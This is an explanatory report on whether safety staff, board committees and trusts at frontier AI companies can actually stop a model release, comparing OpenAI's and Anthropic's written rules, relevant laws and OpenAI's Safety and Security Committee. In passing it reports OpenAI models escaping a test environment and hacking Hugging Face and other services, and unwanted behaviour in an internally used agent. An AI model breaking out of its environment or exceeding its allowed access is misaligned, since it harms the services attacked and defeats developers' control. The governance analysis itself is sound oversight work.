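# Testing in advance whether AI safety staff can halt a deployment

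## What it takes for safety staff to stop a release

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies for handling the dangers those models may pose, and they say that certain people inside the company, such as safety staff, a responsible executive or a board committee, can stop a release. That power matters only when someone important wants to release the model anyway, and such disputes mostly happen out of public view. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its researchers had raised, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself joined calls for a slowdown, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The episode therefore doesn't show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to release the model.

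Whether safety staff could win such a dispute is more a question about organisations than about machine learning. Decades ago, economists developed most of the concepts needed to answer it.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI systems can do. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and other data, adjusting the billions of internal numbers called weights. They usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Employees then begin to use the model inside the company, and public release comes last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists the stages as research in sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment and external deployment. Release can also happen in steps. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government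 asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to give customers access to GPT-5.6 one at a time.

A power to stop only the last stage, public release, does not cover the risks a model poses before then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described these risks in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and a model working on its own inside the company can pursue goals its developers never intended. Training is also harder to undo than deployment. Withdrawing a model from public use ends the risk from outside users, but someone can still steal the weights.

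OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind from the same year. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. They paused access well before any public launch, wrote new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

Many people want a finished model released: the researchers who built it, the product and sales staff with customers waiting, the executives watching rivals, and the investors. Outside events often set the date. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red", an order to drop lesser tasks and focus on one goal, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Conferences also matter,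 such as OpenAI's annual developer day, where observers expected several announcements, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The gaps between models have also become short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models later that month, with another planned for October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). Anyone who objects in the final weeks is therefore asking many colleagues to give up a date they have planned around.

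### Advice, delay, veto and override

A halt is a decision to stop or delay the release or internal use of a model, or to withdraw a model already in use. Safety staff may have quite different powers over that decision. A power of advice lets them recommend a halt, but the person who wants to proceed can decline. A power of delay lets them hold the release for a fixed time, such as until a set of tests has finished, but those who want to proceed can wait. A veto lets them impose a halt without the agreement of the person who wants to proceed. An override is a decision by someone senior to proceed despite a safety objection.

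Safety staff can have a veto over some people and not others. A head of safety who can stop a product manager but not the chief executive has a veto over the manager and an advisory role towards the chief executive. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board, so on that wording the group has no veto over the leadership.

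Written powers and actual influence can come apart in both directions. The standard treatment is by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. What separates the two is information. In their model a superior holds the right to decide among several projects, and a subordinate studies them and proposes one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Both must spend effort to raise those chances. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and the subordinate is, she does best to approve his proposal unread, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

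E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her own effort. The subordinate has real authority in the middle term, that is, with probability (1 − E)·e.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team is in the subordinate's position and understands the risks of a given model 80% of the time. If the chief executive looks into minor releases only 20% of the time, the team in effect decides 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them. If the chief executive closely studies flagship releases 90% of the time, the team's share falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, even though the rules and staff are the same. A long record of accepted recommendations on minor releases is therefore weak evidence that the chief executive would accept one on a contested release.

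Formal authority can also give little real control. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who get involved only when they receive the documents usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Overload and urgency have the same effect because they leave the superior little time to investigate. A board committee that first hears of a risk two days before a launch may be entitled to stop the launch but lack the information to justify doing so.

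Aghion and Tirole assume that at least one project is so bad that a person who knows nothing about the projects would rather do nothing. Their model needs one adjustment for AI releases, because in a company with a launch date, doing nothing may mean letting the launch happen. A safety reviewer can have the same formal power whether a release needs their signature or goes ahead unless they object. But if the reviewer does nothing because they are poorly informed, the release is blocked under the first rule and goes ahead under the second.

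### The five steps of a halt

Every halt needs five things to go right:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. That person reports it to people who can act on it.
3. A decision-maker says stop.
4. Engineers carry out the stop.
5. The stop holds while others press to lift it.

The first requirement can fail, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model, when standard tests missed the behaviour and only monitoring during use caught it. The second depends on the escalation path, the sequence of people and bodies that a safety concern passes through before a decision is made. A finding can get lost or be weakened at each handover. The third depends on formal and real authority.

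The fourth is the easiest to measure. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop doesn't require anyone to report the problem or decide what to do, but it only covers dangers that someone foresaw and wrote into the monitor. Withdrawing a model from a public service is also technically simple, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

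The fifth step, that the halt holds, takes the longest to observe. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in mid-August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. This was a partial pause in training, not a halted release, but it shows how pressure builds against any stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warned of higher development costs and longer waits for business customers. A halt can end and still count as having held, but it fails at this step if it ends because people grew tired of it before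 the company had dealt with the problem.

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time. A company that made its technical shutdown infallible but left the other steps at 90% would raise the total only to 66%. One weak step can lower the total sharply, since four steps at 99% and one at 50% give a total of 48%.

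Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. This is doubtful because launch pressure affects all five steps at once. The people running the tests have less time, colleagues are less receptive to bad news, and the decision-maker has more to lose. Suppose that in half of all cases nobody minds a delay and every step works, while in the other half the release is contested and each step works 80% of the time. Each step still works 90% of the time on average, and the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 59% under independence. But in the contested cases, which are the ones where a veto is needed, the chain succeeds only 33% of the time.

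The steps also influence each other. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people put more effort into finding things out when nobody can overrule them. They may also share more with a superior whose aims are close to their own than with one whose aims differ sharply. Safety staff who expect an override at the third step have less reason to look hard at the first or speak up at the second. An outsider would then see few objections and no overrides, and could easily mistake this for agreement. A severe problem can have the opposite effect, since an alarming result is easier to notice, report and act on. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole chain could work anywhere from 50% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

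### Fixing the test before the result

In a pre-commitment test of the power to halt a release, the people responsible fix the scenario, the pass mark and the consequences before anyone knows the result. For instance, a company and an outside assessor might agree in writing that the assessor will slip a realistic but invented danger report into the preparations for a release during the next three months. The company passes if the release stops within a day. If it fails, it publishes the failure and postpones its next release until it passes a second test. Without such terms, a company that did badly could decide afterwards that the scenario was unrealistic, or that stopping after four days was good enough.

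The idea of gaining something by tying one's own hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" convinces nobody. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, going higher would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

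Schelling also saw that such a commitment fails if the other side cannot see it, or if the third party can be persuaded to cancel the bet, since the seller could offer a modest sum for that. For the same reasons, an AI company's promise to accept the consequences of a failed test binds nobody if the company keeps the terms and the result to itself, or if the assessor is a contractor who will agree to change the terms. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Schelling's buyer binds himself against an opponent, while a company testing its safety staff's veto binds itself against what its leaders may want later.

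### How much a passed test should change one's mind

Some tests are so easy that a company would pass them whether or not its safety staff had any power. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result indicates whether the veto is real. It is the probability of the result if the veto is real, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds that the veto is real by this ratio gives the updated odds.

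Suppose an observer thinks a company's veto is equally likely to be real or empty, and that 90% of companies with a real veto would pass a certain test, as would 80% of companies without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so a pass should raise the observer's belief that the veto is real from 50% to 53%. If only 20% of companies without a real veto would pass, the ratio is 4.5 and a pass should raise that belief to 82%. A failure should lower it from 50% to 33% in the first case and to 11% in the second.

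Companies with a real veto pass at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard the test is to pass without one. An announced exercise with no launch at stake is probably closer to the easy test, since even an executive who would never accept a real delay can go along with a simulated one. An unannounced test that holds up a real product for a week should be closer to the hard one. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and a good test makes that difference in difficulty as large as possible.

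### Why the question has to come early, and what evidence there is

A contested launch is a poor time to discover who can stop it. If safety staff turn out to have no real veto, the model will already be in use, and if its weights have been published, no later decision can undo that. Senior leaders have little time to investigate during a launch, so whoever prepared it has the real control. Any gap in the rules is then interpreted by people whose money and reputation depend on the answer. Months earlier, leaders can agree to a rule without knowing which product it will delay. OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

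Several kinds of evidence are available. The companies' written policies are the easiest to obtain, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability among their common features. An outsider can examine who sits on the board and who can remove them. A company can run drills, in which staff work through a staged safety problem, or send invented findings through its reporting channels to see where they end up. Other evidence comes from past releases that somebody stopped, delayed or pushed through, and from resignations and disputes that became public. Older industries, such as aviation, spaceflight and banking, have records of what happened when safety or risk staff objected. Outside assessors working inside the company are a newer source. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November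 2026, names four such organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which work under protocols that cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes.

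## What the companies' written rules say about who decides

Anyone can read a company's published rules on halting a release, without the company's help and before any dispute arises. Most large developers now include them in a safety framework, their policy for severe risks. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks each run to about 20 pages, and the rules on who decides fill only one or two of them. Those pages establish formal authority and are a poor guide to real authority, but they show whether safety staff could cite a rule if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

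### Six questions for a reader

1. Who decides by default? The answer should be a named post or body. A phrase such as "the model may be approved" leaves it open.
2. What happens if safety staff and the chief executive disagree? The rules may give one side the last word, require both to agree, or send the dispute to the board.
3. Who appoints and dismisses the safety decision-maker? A chief executive who can replace an objector can get round the objection, though it may take time and cause a scandal.
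4. Who can amend the rule, and how fast? A rule does little to restrain someone who can rewrite it on the morning of a launch.
5. Does it cover internal deployment, or only public release?
6. What penalty follows a breach? Without one, the company risks only embarrassment, and only if someone finds out.

A veto gives its holder less power if the chief executive can dismiss that person or rewrite the rule that grants the veto, so the rules on vetoes, dismissals and rule changes have to be read together.

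### OpenAI: the chief executive has the last word

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) named the chief executive, or anyone the chief executive designated, as the default decision-maker. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assessed the evidence, and its chair sent the leadership a proposal with reasons. OpenAI added that the leadership could decide without the SAG, which had no ability to "filibuster", so the group could neither veto a decision nor delay it.

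OpenAI kept this arrangement in the April 2025 version and made the leadership responsible for accepting any risk that remains after safeguards. Neither version bars the chief executive from designating someone who is also in charge of the launch. But the SAG gained the final say on whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, which matters because a model outside the framework gets no review under it.

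If the SAG and the chief executive disagree, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board steps in. Both the 2023 and 2025 rules let the board reverse a decision or order a different course, but they differ in how the board would hear of a dispute. Under the 2023 rules, the SAG's chair sent each case to both the leadership and the board, both received a monthly report, and the board received documents without having to ask. Under the 2025 rules, the SAG's recommendations go to the leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but it would need to know about a dispute to request a report on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board kept its formal authority but lost, at least on paper, some of the information it needs for real authority.

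Neither the 2023 rules nor the 2025 rules make a launch wait for the board. Suppose the SAG finds a model's safeguards inadequate on a Tuesday and the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday. Under the 2023 rules, the directors should receive the SAG's case when the leadership does and would have perhaps two days to act. Under the 2025 rules, the company could launch before any director knew of the objection.

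The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version doesn't include that promise. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew, so a chief executive can remove a member who objects by letting their term expire.

As with decisions about models, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides. Neither version sets a waiting period, so a chief executive could change a rule and rely on the new wording the same day. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival.

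The 2025 rules are stronger than the 2023 rules on internal use. The 2023 rules applied to training runs but had no separate provision for models that only employees use. The 2025 rules cover significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the state of the art, even if they are used only inside the company. They also contain something close to an automatic halt. If a model reaches the capability level called Critical, such as the ability to conduct AI research without people, OpenAI is to stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The SAG judges whether a model has reached that level, but its conclusion goes to the leadership as a recommendation.

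Any OpenAI employee can report a breach of the rules, and the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It names no penalty and does not commit to withdrawing a model released in breach of the rules.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed in May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law. It says a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say who approves it. Of the two documents, only the Preparedness Framework names a decision-maker, in its appendix. They also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. A danger that might kill 200 people is therefore covered only by the newer document, which doesn't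 name a decision-maker.

The newer document is more exact about amendments. The SAG, several heads of safety, security and legal departments, or the executive leadership may propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so a new rule could govern a release for up to a month before outsiders learn of it.

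### Anthropic: two people decide together

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. If they decided to deploy, they first had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects members of the board.

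The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The policy's web page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists it as the latest version (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO still make the final determination together, and the RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. Read literally, this lets the RSO veto a release by refusing to approve it. OpenAI's documents give no safety official a similar power.

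However, the policy has no rule for a deadlock. It does not require a release to wait while the chief executive and the RSO disagree, or send the dispute to the board. It also does not specify who appoints and dismisses the RSO, and calls them only "a designated member of staff". If the chief executive chooses the RSO, the chief executive could get around a veto by replacing them. A rule that only the board could remove the RSO would close much of this gap.

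Since version 2.2, Anthropic has also tied the joint decision less closely to individual launches. The chief executive and the RSO now approve a Risk Report, a published assessment that covers many models and appears every three to six months rather than with each release. They share their decision with the board and the LTBT "promptly" after approving the report, whereas the earlier rule required notice before deployment. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy does not specify a joint sign-off for it. Between reports, the formal check on a launch is the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions.

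The current policy is stricter in one situation. Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The board's silence therefore doesn't count as approval, whereas an OpenAI release goes ahead unless OpenAI's board intervenes. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the people best placed to judge are the two executives who would otherwise decide alone.

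The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026 and affected what a safety officer could demand. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. It can still choose to pause at other times. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

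This weakens the RSO's position in a dispute. Under the old policy, the RSO could argue that the company had to stop because required safeguards were missing. Now the RSO will usually have to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, a matter of judgement on which the two may disagree.

Commentators disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a forum post written in a personal capacity, answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The two points are compatible, since people relied on a promise that the text had always allowed Anthropic to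 take back. A company that controls the amendment procedure can release itself from its framework, unlike Schelling's buyer, who could not release himself from his bet.

That procedure is still harder to use than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the LTBT, so the chief executive cannot change the policy alone. Anthropic publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, but the policy requires no minimum notice. After version 3.0, Anthropic revised the policy four times in 134 days, between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At least one of these revisions, version 3.2 in April, strengthened the rules by giving the LTBT the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

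Most of the policy's requirements for internal deployment apply after deployment has begun. Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either of acting against its developers' intentions or of automating research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that such a model is in internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, which the RSP does not describe.

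Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for violations. It adds a channel for reporting them and a yearly outside review, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, included in its change log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and those in one domain weren't designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay matters little, and the company disclosed it voluntarily, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.

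### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, alongside a council on artificial general intelligence made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. With a committee, a reader also needs to know who sits on it and whether one member can block a release or a majority can approve it over objections. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a governance section. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

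Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, provides for review by senior decision-makers and ties the outcome to a risk rating. Meta does not release a model rated high-risk until safeguards have lowered the rating, and it stops developing one rated critical. At both companies, a safety objection prevails if senior executives accept it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks. An employee can easily have that responsibility without the right to stop a release.

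### The OpenAI and Anthropic answers compared

| Question | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides by default? | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive or designate | Not named; refers to the April 2025 appendix | Chief executive and RSO together |
| What if safety staff and the chief executive disagree? | Chief executive prevails; board may reverse | Chief executive prevails; board may reverse | Not stated | Both must approve; no rule for a deadlock |
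| Who appoints the safety decision-maker? | Leadership appoints the SAG, consulting the board | Leadership appoints the SAG | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can amend the rule, and how fast? | Leadership, subject to board reversal; no waiting period | Leadership, subject to board reversal; no waiting period | Legal department runs the process; publication within 30 days | Board, consulting the LTBT; publication by the effective date |
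| Does it cover internal deployment? | Training runs only | Yes, for significant new agents | In some cases, for risks of models evading oversight | Yes, mostly through later reporting |
| What penalty follows a breach? | None stated | Unspecified corrective action | Plan to correct breaches of the EU code | Unspecified corrective action |

### What the law requires

Companies' frameworks were not legally binding until California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the law's requirements on catastrophic risk as the first of their kind in the United States. The main duties fall on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal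 governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and bars retaliation against those employees. Developers must give whoever files a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law's transparency duties, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a fine alone would rarely outweigh the value of a launch. A public lawsuit might hurt the company more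 by damaging its reputation.

OpenAI designated its May 2026 document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and its RSP remains voluntary. The RSP contains the clause requiring the RSO's approval, so breaking that clause would not necessarily break California law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

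The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about internal responsibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is done properly. They must provide enough resources to the people responsible, tell staff about the company's whistleblower policy, and follow their own safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the underlying AI Act is binding. It allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but does not list a right to stop a release among that board's powers.

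None of these laws gives safety staff a veto. They mostly require companies to follow rules that the companies write themselves, so a chief executive who overrides the SAG in the way OpenAI's framework permits breaks no rule. This is partly because of which bills passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws are no longer sufficient and that governments need to play a larger part.

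### What a text cannot show

A company's written rules are evidence of whether its safety staff can halt a deployment, but they don't settle the question. A company can write a veto into its rules without meaning to honour it, and safety staff can have real power that no document mentions. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of companies with a real veto put it in writing, and that 20% of companies without one also have a written veto. An observer who initially thinks a company is 50% likely to have a real veto should raise that to 75% on finding a written one and lower it to 33% on finding none.

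Much also depends on who interprets the rules, which in a contested release could matter more than who votes on the outcome. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what counts as a "strong argument" for safety. Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether either standard was met. At Anthropic, the RSO makes judgement calls about what the policy means. At OpenAI, the SAG assesses whether safeguards are adequate, but the leadership makes the final decision.

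The documents don't show how people use their powers. OpenAI's board has had a written right to reverse deployment decisions since December 2023, but the wording doesn't show whether it has ever used that right. Nor do the rules show whether directors receive a report in time to read it, or whether an RSO who refused to approve a flagship model would keep the job. Custom can also give safety staff more influence than the rules do. A chief executive who is formally free to ignore the SAG may never do so, perhaps because its members would resign.

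## Board committees and trusts that can stop a release

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so it is the only body inside a company that can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI has given that task to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members come from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot stop a release itself, but it elects directors who can.

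### What a board veto needs

To stop a release reliably, a board needs independent members, its own information, staff, legal force, and the ability to survive using its power.

Independent members lose neither money nor position if a launch is delayed. A director who owns shares in one of the company's suppliers, or runs a business that depends on its models, may lose money. Directors can also only object to dangers they know about. If the executives who want to launch also write the board's briefing, those executives choose which test results the directors see.

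Most directors have full-time jobs elsewhere, and the safety report on a frontier model can run to more than a hundred pages. Directors need staff to read the report, notice which tests are missing and question the people who did the testing.

Legal force means a halt binds the company and somebody can go to court if the company ignores it. Survival means the directors keep their seats and powers after a halt. If they lose their seats a month after stopping a launch, their successors will hesitate to stop another.

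### How OpenAI's committee gained a written power to halt

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

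According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns. This left it unclear whether the committee could act without the full board, on which Altman still sat.

The power became more definite in October 2025. OpenAI wanted a corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Because its parent was a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, it negotiated with the attorneys general of both states. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the final plan, OpenAI moved the business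 into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI also accepted these terms on safety:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
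- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds.
- The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety.
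- Within a year, the Foundation must have a second director who does not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model that meets every threshold, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. This puts it in a much stronger position than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But OpenAI has not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so employees who read only that document would not learn that the SSC can halt a release.

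Even with the rule against considering shareholders' interests, an executive could sincerely argue for an early release. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the executive could say that releasing early benefits more people. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times over nine filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. But Delaware's attorney general described the mission as including safe development.

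The Foundation also has money at stake. At the time of the restructuring, it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will receive additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this incentive could bias the SSC towards speed. The campaign's members, lawyers and AI policy advocates, had fought OpenAI's original plan but considered the final terms a substantial improvement.

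Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured OpenAI would prioritise safety.

### Two delays and no pushback

A few days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers his committee already had. He said the SSC could "request delays of model releases" until the company had put certain safeguards in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or could have no practical effect.

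Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which took these statements from the trial transcript, judged that OpenAI was complying with the term on halting releases, although it criticized the company in other respects.

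Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the committee has affected release dates. It also suggests that major releases normally wait for the SSC's review.

It is weaker evidence that the SSC could win a dispute. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the agreements let the SSC require them. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accepted decisions they disliked because they knew the SSC would prevail. But they may have had little reason to object, for instance because engineers needed the extra weeks anyway.

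Suppose 60% of companies with a real board veto would produce a record like this one, and so would 40% of companies whose committee prevails only when the leadership doesn't mind. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an observer who started with a 50% probability that the veto is real should move to 60%. A delay that the chief executive had opposed in writing would be much stronger evidence. If half the companies with a real veto had such a case on record, but only 5% of the others did, the ratio would be 10 and the observer should move from 50% to 91%. Once a delayed model is out, OpenAI could provide this kind of evidence by publishing how long the SSC held it back and who objected to the delay.

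### Overlapping boards, part-time directors and unpublished terms

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director with both seats owes one duty to the Foundation's mission and another to the company, whose investors expect a return. These duties should coincide on safety questions, where the company's directors must consider only the mission. The conflict is therefore most likely to arise over whether something counts as a safety question. The attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the SSC's members decide, but OpenAI has not published the limits of the committee's remit.

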